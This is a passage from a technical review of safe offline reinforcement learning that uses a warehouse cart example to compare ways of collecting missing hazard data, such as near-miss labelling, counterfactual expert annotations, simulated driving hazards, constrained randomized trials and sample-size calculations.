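An agent can also end up in situations its log never covered. *SENTINEL* (2026) criticizes training on recorded runs because the agent learns to imitate another policy's actions, not to handle the states its own actions lead to. Similarly, a cart trained on an operator's stops is in a situation its log never covered if it continues past the edge.

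There is some evidence that safe behavior survives later training on data unrelated to safety. *Safety Training May Persist* used DPO to make agents safer and then trained them for helpfulness alone. The agents kept 84 percent of the safety they had gained. The original developers had already given all the models safety training, so a model without that background might lose more.

Another approach gives the agent the option to refuse, which is similar to the cart's brake. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) train agents to make a plan, check whether it is safe, and then act or refuse. The training compares whole runs in pairs, which can show that one run was more dangerous than another even when both got the same score. Harmful behavior fell by up to half on tests unlike the training data, and performance on harmless tasks stayed the same or improved.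 But the option to refuse helps only if the agent recognises when to use it, and the remaining harmful behavior shows that it often did not.

Developers can also let an agent make its mistakes with simulated tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* cites ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate the tools' replies, so that risky actions can be found without real consequences. This restores some of the safety of sampling text, but developers have to trust the simulation. A language model can probably predict what a standard delete command will do, but not that a company's harmless-sounding cleanup script also erases the only backup, unless someone has written that down.

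## What new data would close the gap?

A company that wants to run its cart without an operator needs information that a longer log of the same kind would never contain. It can seek that information without adding danger by keeping better records of what already happens, asking experts, or running simulations, though the results of the last two are only as good as the experts or the simulator. Real trials give the most direct evidence, but they expose someone or something to the hazard.

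### Recording rescues and near misses

The cart's log records each of the 20 stops only as a fast run with a reward of 0. The operator could, without any risk, have marked these runs as rescues and noted why the stop seemed necessary, how fast the cart was moving when it reached the edge, and whether it was already slowing down. If the cart had nearly stopped by itself in most of these runs, p (the probability of a fall if the cart carries on) is probably low. If it was still gaining speed, the company should worry more.

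Near misses are also useful for building realistic tests. *RCG* (2025) describes a method for testing driving software. The method first learns to tell safe from unsafe behavior in everyday traffic, where accidents are extremely scarce, then refines this with a small number of real crashes and near misses. It uses the result to make simulated drivers dangerous in plausible ways. A company that deletes records of near misses because nothing was damaged loses this data.

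Often the only safety label is whether someone stopped the run. In the method from Gelo and colleagues, each step's penalty is the change it makes in the predicted chance of a stop. The last step's penalty is then adjusted so that the penalties add up to 1 for a stopped run and 0 for any other. With perfect predictions, choosing to go fast on the ramp would get a penalty of 0.1, because one fast cart in ten ends in a stop. Reaching the edge would add another 0.9. A fast run that arrives would get 0.1 followed by −0.1.

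Since the totals don't change, even poor predictions don't affect which policies stay within a limit on average cost. Good predictions still help by giving the learner information earlier in a run about where the risk arose.

Real operators react late or press stop needlessly, so Gelo and colleagues also tested the method with wrong labels. In one test they shifted stops by up to 15 steps, and in another they reversed the labels on 20 percent of runs. Violations increased less than with two other ways of using the labels. However, the method finds associations, not causes, so if the heaviest loads always travelled in red carts, it might classify red carts as unsafe instead of heavy loads. The logs consisted of 5,000 runs per task by programs trained to ignore safety, so they contained far more violations than a careful operator's log would.

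Sometimes nobody knows at which moment a run went wrong. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, handle this by marking whole runs as bad. In their tests, the learner had 50 bad runs and 200 unmarked ones, which were a mixture of good and bad, and it saw no rewards or costs. The method works as follows:

1. Draw a group of K short pieces from the bad runs and another K from the unmarked runs.
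2. Have a neural network give every step a cost between 0 and 1. Add up the costs in each piece and average them over the group.
3. Adjust the network so that the bad group scores higher, by minimising −log σ(bad score − unmarked score), with σ as in the DPO loss.
4. Train a policy to imitate the unmarked runs, with a weight of exp(−cost/β) on each, so that runs with a low estimated cost count most. The constant β sets how strongly.

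The method compares groups because a single unmarked run may be bad too. If only 5 percent of the unmarked runs were good, 64 random draws would still include at least one good run 96 percent of the time.

SafeMIL was safer than four other methods on three simulated tasks with speed limits. Results on three navigation tasks were mixed, and one other method was safer at driving in a circle. Burnwal and colleagues report a median safety result 3.7 times better than the best alternative. They picked the bad runs from the quarter with the most safety violations, so the labels were unusually clear.

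For the cart, the company could mark the 20 stopped runs as bad. All of them were fast and nearly all the others were slow, so the network would probably learn to treat speed itself as bad. The policy would then go slowly both at the loading dock, where it should, and at the painted line, where it doesn't need to.

Which runs the company should label depends on what it wants to know. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) uses labels on whole runs, drawn at random from the log, to calibrate a safety guarantee. If the cart's log did not mark stops and a reviewer watched 300 random runs, the reviewer would have a 54 percent chance of seeing no stops. In that case, the reviewer could conclude with 95 percent confidence that at most about 1 percent of the logged runs contained one. Someone looking for hazards would do better to watch every run that ended early, but could not use that selection to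 estimate how common stops are.

Reviewers may find it easier to say which of two runs was safer than to score either. But *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) points out that rankings do not show how large a cost is. Runs with costs of 0, 1 and 2 have an average cost of 1. If the worst run had a cost of 100 instead, the ranking would be the same but the average would be about 34.

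### Asking what would have happened

Even perfect labels describe only what the carts did, and no cart kept going once it reached the edge. The company could ask an engineer what would have happened if the operator had not pressed stop. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, call such an answer a *counterfactual annotation*. They propose using these annotations as an intermediate step between evaluating a policy on old records and trying it on patients.

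Adding the answers to the log as extra records gives the wrong result, even if every answer is right. In an example from Tang and Wiens, half of all patients always score 1 and the other half always score 0, so every policy is worth 0.5. The log has one patient of each type. An expert correctly says that the first patient would also have scored 1 under the other treatment. With that answer added, two of the three records are for the first type, and the estimate rises to 0.67.

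Tang and Wiens instead split each record's weight between what happened and what the experts say would have happened. If experts answer for every alternative and all the actions get equal weight, a one-decision record contributes

π(a | s) × r + the sum over the other actions a′ of π(a′ | s) × g(a′),

where π is the target policy, a is the logged action, r is its reward and g(a′) is the expert's answer for a′. Each record still counts once, so the mix of situations stays the same.

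Any systematic error in the answers affects the estimate in proportion to how much the estimate relies on them. With equal weights, the resulting bias is the average, over the situations and actions the target policy would produce, of

(1 − b(a | s)) × (the experts' average error for that action),

where b is the behavior policy. If the operator had let half the carts carry on, half of the experts' error would remain. The operator let none go, so b is 0 and all of it remains.

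Suppose the engineer thinks that 5 percent of carts would fall after carrying on, but 15 percent actually would. The estimate for going fast without the operator is then 2 − 10.2 × 0.05 = 1.49, but the true value is 0.47. The company would go fast and earn about half as much as it would by going slowly. Asking ten more engineers would not help if they all relied on the same wrong drawing of the ramp. The operator has never seen a cart carry on, so may not be the best person to ask either.

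The question is harder when a policy makes several decisions, because the expert has to predict the total reward if the other action is taken now and the *target* policy makes every later decision. Doctors are more likely to imagine that their usual practice would follow. Tang and Wiens measured how much this matters in a sepsis simulator, using 50 logs of 1,000 simulated patients each. The simulator generated the answers, so they knew how large the errors were.

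| How the estimate used the answers | Typical error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| No answers | 0.113 | 77 |
| Correct answers added as extra records | 0.128 | 207 |
| Correct answers, with split weights | 0.013 | 994 |
| Answers that assume usual practice follows, with split weights | 0.070 | 994 |
| The same answers after a correction | 0.028 | 994 |

The correction uses a model fitted to the log to estimate how far the target policy's results would differ from usual practice. That model is least reliable where the log has gaps. The effective sample sizes also need careful interpretation because they count opinions as patients, and the figure of 994 would be the same whether those opinions were right or wrong.

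Experts would also have to answer about six million questions for the sepsis log that Gottesman and colleagues used, because it has about 250,000 decisions with 24 untried alternatives each. For the cart, the company needs answers for only 20 stops, and the question is essentially the same at each one.

To use answers of unknown quality, *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) combines a fitted model of outcomes with a weighted correction from the log, and finds that the answers should be used only in the model. If the weights are correct and the log contains every action the target policy would take, the logged outcomes then correct for bias in the answers, on average. In the paper's simulations, random disagreement among the answers did little harm, but a consistent error made the other ways of using them much worse.

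Mandyam and colleagues also tested this on hospital records of patients who received potassium. The log covered patients without kidney disease, and the target policy was how doctors treat patients with kidney disease, who get lower doses. The researchers could check their estimates because the records included outcomes for the patients with kidney disease. With 100 annotations written by o1, a language model from OpenAI, their method had the smallest error of those tested. The method with split weights had the largest, which suggests that the annotations were imperfect.

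This protection doesn't apply at the edge of the ramp, because the log has no record of a cart carrying on there. Without a real outcome to correct the engineer's answer, the estimate repeats it. CANDOR can make expert opinion safer to use for a practical violation, but the company still has to trust the expert for a structural one.

### Simulating the hazard

Researchers on automated driving have gone furthest in creating dangerous records without danger. Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, turn ordinary recorded drives into near-collisions:

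1. Rebuild the recorded scene as a three-dimensional model in which vehicles can be moved.
2. Choose a point on the car's recorded path, and plan a route for another vehicle that reaches the point at the same moment.
3. Plan an escape for the car by steering or braking. Reject a head-on threat from a moving vehicle if no steering escape exists.
4. Produce the camera images the car would have seen, repair visible faults with an image model, and discard scenes that still look wrong.
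5. Train the driving program on a mixture of ordinary drives and the new scenes, with the planned escape as the correct response.

Theocharous and colleagues tried to create 1,060 threats from 53 recorded scenes and found a feasible path for 979. After all the checks, they had 188 usable scenes and trained two driving programs on 100 of them. They tested the programs in NeuroNCAP, a separate simulator that puts cars on collision courses. The collision rate of one program, SparseDrive, fell from 52.7 to 28.2 percent.

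The other program, UniAD, improved only modestly in NeuroNCAP, although its planned paths had become much closer to the correct escapes. Comparing its paths with recorded or planned ones doesn't show what happens when each of its choices changes its next input. SparseDrive's result may also be somewhat optimistic, because its performance peaked after two rounds of training and then declined, and Theocharous and colleagues reported the result from the peak.

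The benefit of training on generated hazards also depends on which program they were designed for. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, train a simplified copy of a driving program and use it to find scenes that would make that program crash. Each scene again comes with a safe escape. Training on 50 such scenes reduced the collision rate of one program, SparseDrive, from 28.0 to 12.2 percent, and that of another, DiffusionDrive, from 37.5 to 19.2 percent. When DiffusionDrive trained on SparseDrive's scenes instead, its rate fell by 6.7 points, compared with 18.3 with its own. Hazards generated for one program may therefore be of limited use for its successor.

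In NeuroNCAP, SparseDrive's collision rate before the extra training was 52.7 percent in one study and 28.0 percent in the other. The set-ups must have differed, so the two improvements can't be compared directly. Neither rate estimates how often the program would crash on real roads.

Changing how other vehicles behave can't produce every hazard if the scene starts out harmless. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, instead generate starting positions that are likely to become dangerous. In tests with 12 combinations of driving program and simulated traffic, this substantially increased the number of collisions that were the tested car's fault. In the warehouse, this would mean starting a cart at the edge instead of waiting for one to slide there.

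Programs can learn to handle artificial hazards without getting better at real ones. *OnCue* (2026) generates hazards hidden behind other objects, so it also tests its trained programs on naturally occurring encounters. It found 148 suitable encounters in 300 portions of a large driving dataset. These are enough for a rough check, but the two driving programs' original training data may have included some of them.

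A simulator could run a million carts past the edge, but they would fall only if the programmer had put a drop there. The runs would give a precise value of p for the simulator but no information about p in the warehouse. Once someone has measured the drop and the friction of the floor, a simulator could help show how speed and load affect whether a cart stops in time.

Generating more data from the log itself doesn't avoid this. *OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) creates safe and rewarding runs for logs that have too few of them, but the model that assigns costs to the new runs is trained on the original log. If it were trained only on the cart's log, nothing in the data would lead it to give any generated run a cost above 0.

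### Randomizing within limits

A company can run real trials without being reckless by changing how often its current system takes each action and recording the probabilities it used. Because chance then decides between the actions, unrecorded factors can't influence the choice, which removes the confounding found in hospital records.

The most informative probabilities depend on what the company already knows. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, study this for single decisions that either succeed or fail. If nothing is known about the rewards or the policy to be judged, the safest choice statistically is to take all actions equally often. If both are known, the best choice is to take each action with a probability proportional to

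π(a | x) × √μ(a, x),

where π is the target policy and μ is the probability of success for action a in situation x. In one simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 records concentrated on the ten that seemed most promising gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records spread evenly.

When the outcome is harm, the same formula favors riskier actions. If μ is the probability of an accident and the target policy uses two actions equally, the design takes an action with a 1 percent risk ten times as often as one with a 0.01 percent risk. This is the most efficient way to measure harm, but it also causes more of it, so a designer has to add a limit.

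Many companies limit the reward they lose while collecting data by following their present policy most of the time and choosing at random otherwise. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) shows that this is usually wasteful. Suppose the present policy takes three actions with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the company wants to keep at least 80 percent of its average reward, whatever each action turns out to be worth. Each action must then keep at least 80 percent of its present probability, or 0.08, 0.24 and 0.48. Zhu and Kveton give the remaining 0.2 to the rarest actions until their probabilities are equal, which produces 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48. Choosing at random as often as the limit allows produces 0.205, 0.315 and 0.48, so it would take 27 percent longer to collect the same number of records of the rarest action.

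With the same limit, the cart could go fast in 21.6 percent of runs instead of 2 percent. But the guarantee assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a fall scores −100. The company could rescale the rewards so that a fall counts as 0 and a fast arrival as 1. Keeping 80 percent of the present average would then allow an average of −19 per run in the original units, the same as if one run in five ended in a fall. Requiring 99.9 percent would limit the loss to about 0.1 per run, but the share of fast runs could rise only from 2 to 2.1 percent. If the company knows the range of rewards for each speed, a second version of the method can use it and may allow more fast runs.

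Limiting the safety cost of data collection is more direct. In *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024) look for the most informative way to collect data whose expected cost, from every state onwards, is at most 1 + ε times that of the target policy. They set ε to 0 in their tests, so collecting the data should cost no more than running the target policy. In a simulated grid, their method's cost per run was about 15 percent lower than the target policy's, while that of a method that ignored safety was about 60 percent higher. For equal accuracy, their method's total cost was 57.5 percent lower in the grid and 25 to 57.5 percent lower on five simulated robot tasks.

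This limit would not protect the cart, because it is relative to the policy under evaluation, which would send the cart over the edge in a tenth of its runs at the loading dock. The method also estimates costs from the existing log, which records no falls, so it would probably estimate a cost of 0 for everything. When the log is too small, Chen and colleagues recommend running the target policy, but the warehouse company is trying to avoid that experiment.

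Another limitation for safety work is that the method may skip actions whose expected reward is 0. Records of those actions would not change its estimate of reward, but they could still be needed to estimate cost.

### Trials with a rescue ready

A robot can also continue learning in the real world after training on a log, as long as something intervenes when it is close to failing. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) use three kinds of demonstration: successful runs, failures, and recoveries from near-failures. They train one policy for the task, another for recovery, and a model that predicts failures a few steps ahead. During the real-world trials, the model estimates the risk of each action the task policy proposes, and the recovery policy acts instead if that risk is above a threshold. Only the task policy keeps learning, because there is too little failure data to update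 the recovery policy safely.

Li and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that pushed fragile objects, avoided moving obstacles and played a simple form of soccer. Failures that needed a person to step in fell by 73.1 percent on average, and performance rose by 11.3 percent. About a quarter of the failures remained, which is tolerable when a failure topples an object but not when it injures a person.

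The method also needs examples of failure before the trials begin, and a recovery policy that nearly always works. Someone would have to stage falls, for instance with an empty cart. Recovery is possible only if the cart has a brake, and only while braking can still stop it. Within that limit, the operator could brake a few centimetres later each time and record how far the cart slides. The company would then know more about the approach to the edge, but still nothing about what happens once the operator can no longer stop the cart.

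### How many trials the cart needs

To measure p directly, the company has to let carts carry on without the operator pressing the button. It could hang a net below the edge so that a fall does no damage. By the rule of three, 31 trials without a fall would put p below 0.097 with 95 percent confidence. The break-even point is 0.098, so going fast would then be better on average than going slowly. After 300 trials without a fall, p would be below 1 percent at the same confidence level. Since one in ten fast runs reaches the edge, at most 0.1 percent of fast runs would end in a fall.

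How long this takes depends on how the carts get to the edge.

| How the carts reach the edge | Runs for 31 trials | Runs for 300 trials |
|---|---|---|
| At the logged rate, with 2 percent of runs fast | 15,500 | 150,000 |
| With 21.6 percent of runs fast | 1,400 | 13,900 |
| With half of all runs fast | 620 | 6,000 |
| Started at the edge | 31 | 300 |

These figures assume that the operator lets every cart continue. If the operator let only one in twenty continue, the first row would need 20 times as many runs, or three million for 300 trials.

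Starting the cart at the edge is quickest, but a cart placed there by hand may behave differently from one that slid there. The company would have to reproduce the speeds, angles and loads of real slides, which it can do only if the operator recorded them. It should also spread the trials over wet and dry days, because 300 trials on one dry afternoon would provide little evidence about how the cart behaves on a wet floor.

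The slower design, with half the runs fast, also improves the estimate of how often carts slide, which is based on only 20 slides. If the true rate were 14 percent instead of 10, the break-even value of p would be about 0.07, and the company would need 43 trials without a fall instead of 31. A sensible plan would be to start a few dozen carts at the edge, then make half the runs fast only if those trials go well.

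Trials would reveal danger much sooner than they could establish safety. At the loading dock, the first two carts would both land in the net. If p were at the break-even point, both would land there less than 1 percent of the time, so the company could stop testing after those two.

The outcome is less certain for intermediate values of p. If p were 0.05, going fast would be the better choice, but 31 trials would have an 80 percent chance of producing at least one fall. If the company had planned 47 trials from the start, it could still conclude that p is below 0.098 after one fall. To have a good chance of showing that going fast is the better choice when p is 0.05, it would need roughly 200 trials and should expect about ten falls into the net.

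A positive average is also a low standard. A company that allowed only one fall per 100,000 fast runs would have to show that p is below 0.01 percent, which takes 30,000 trials without a fall.

### When nobody should run the trials

The net makes these trials acceptable. Without it, the company could learn how often carts fall only by letting them crash, possibly onto someone below. Many hazards have no comparable safeguard. No hospital could randomly leave the sickest sepsis patients untreated to fill the gap that Gottesman and colleagues found.

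A trial is easier to defend if the harm is reversible, the people at risk have agreed to it, and informed experts disagree about which option is better. When every doctor gives the same treatment, they usually have a reason, and their agreement is why the log contains no other treatment. The gaps that matter most for safety are therefore often the ones nobody is allowed to fill deliberately. A company can sometimes test a milder version of the hazard, such as an empty cart on a lower ramp, but it has to argue that the result carries over to the real hazard.

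If no acceptable trial exists, the company can restrict the policy to situations the log covers and hand control to a person in all others. The cart could always go slowly, which earns 1 per run, or go fast with the operator still at the edge, which earns 1.8 based on the logged figures.

We also need new data to test the handover to the operator. The operator stopped all 20 carts that reached the edge, but that record is consistent with missing up to 14 percent of them. Showing that the operator misses fewer than 1 percent would take about 300 stops without a miss. The operator's job would also change, because a cart would reach the edge once in ten runs if every cart went fast, compared with about once in 500 in the log. The operator might improve with practice or tire from the extra work, and we can't tell which from the old log.

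The cart must also hand over control while the operator can still stop it. The company therefore has to draw the boundary inside the region where stopping is known to work, with a margin for the operator's reaction time. At 2 metres per second, an operator who takes one second to respond needs the alarm at least 2 metres before the last point at which the brake can stop the cart.
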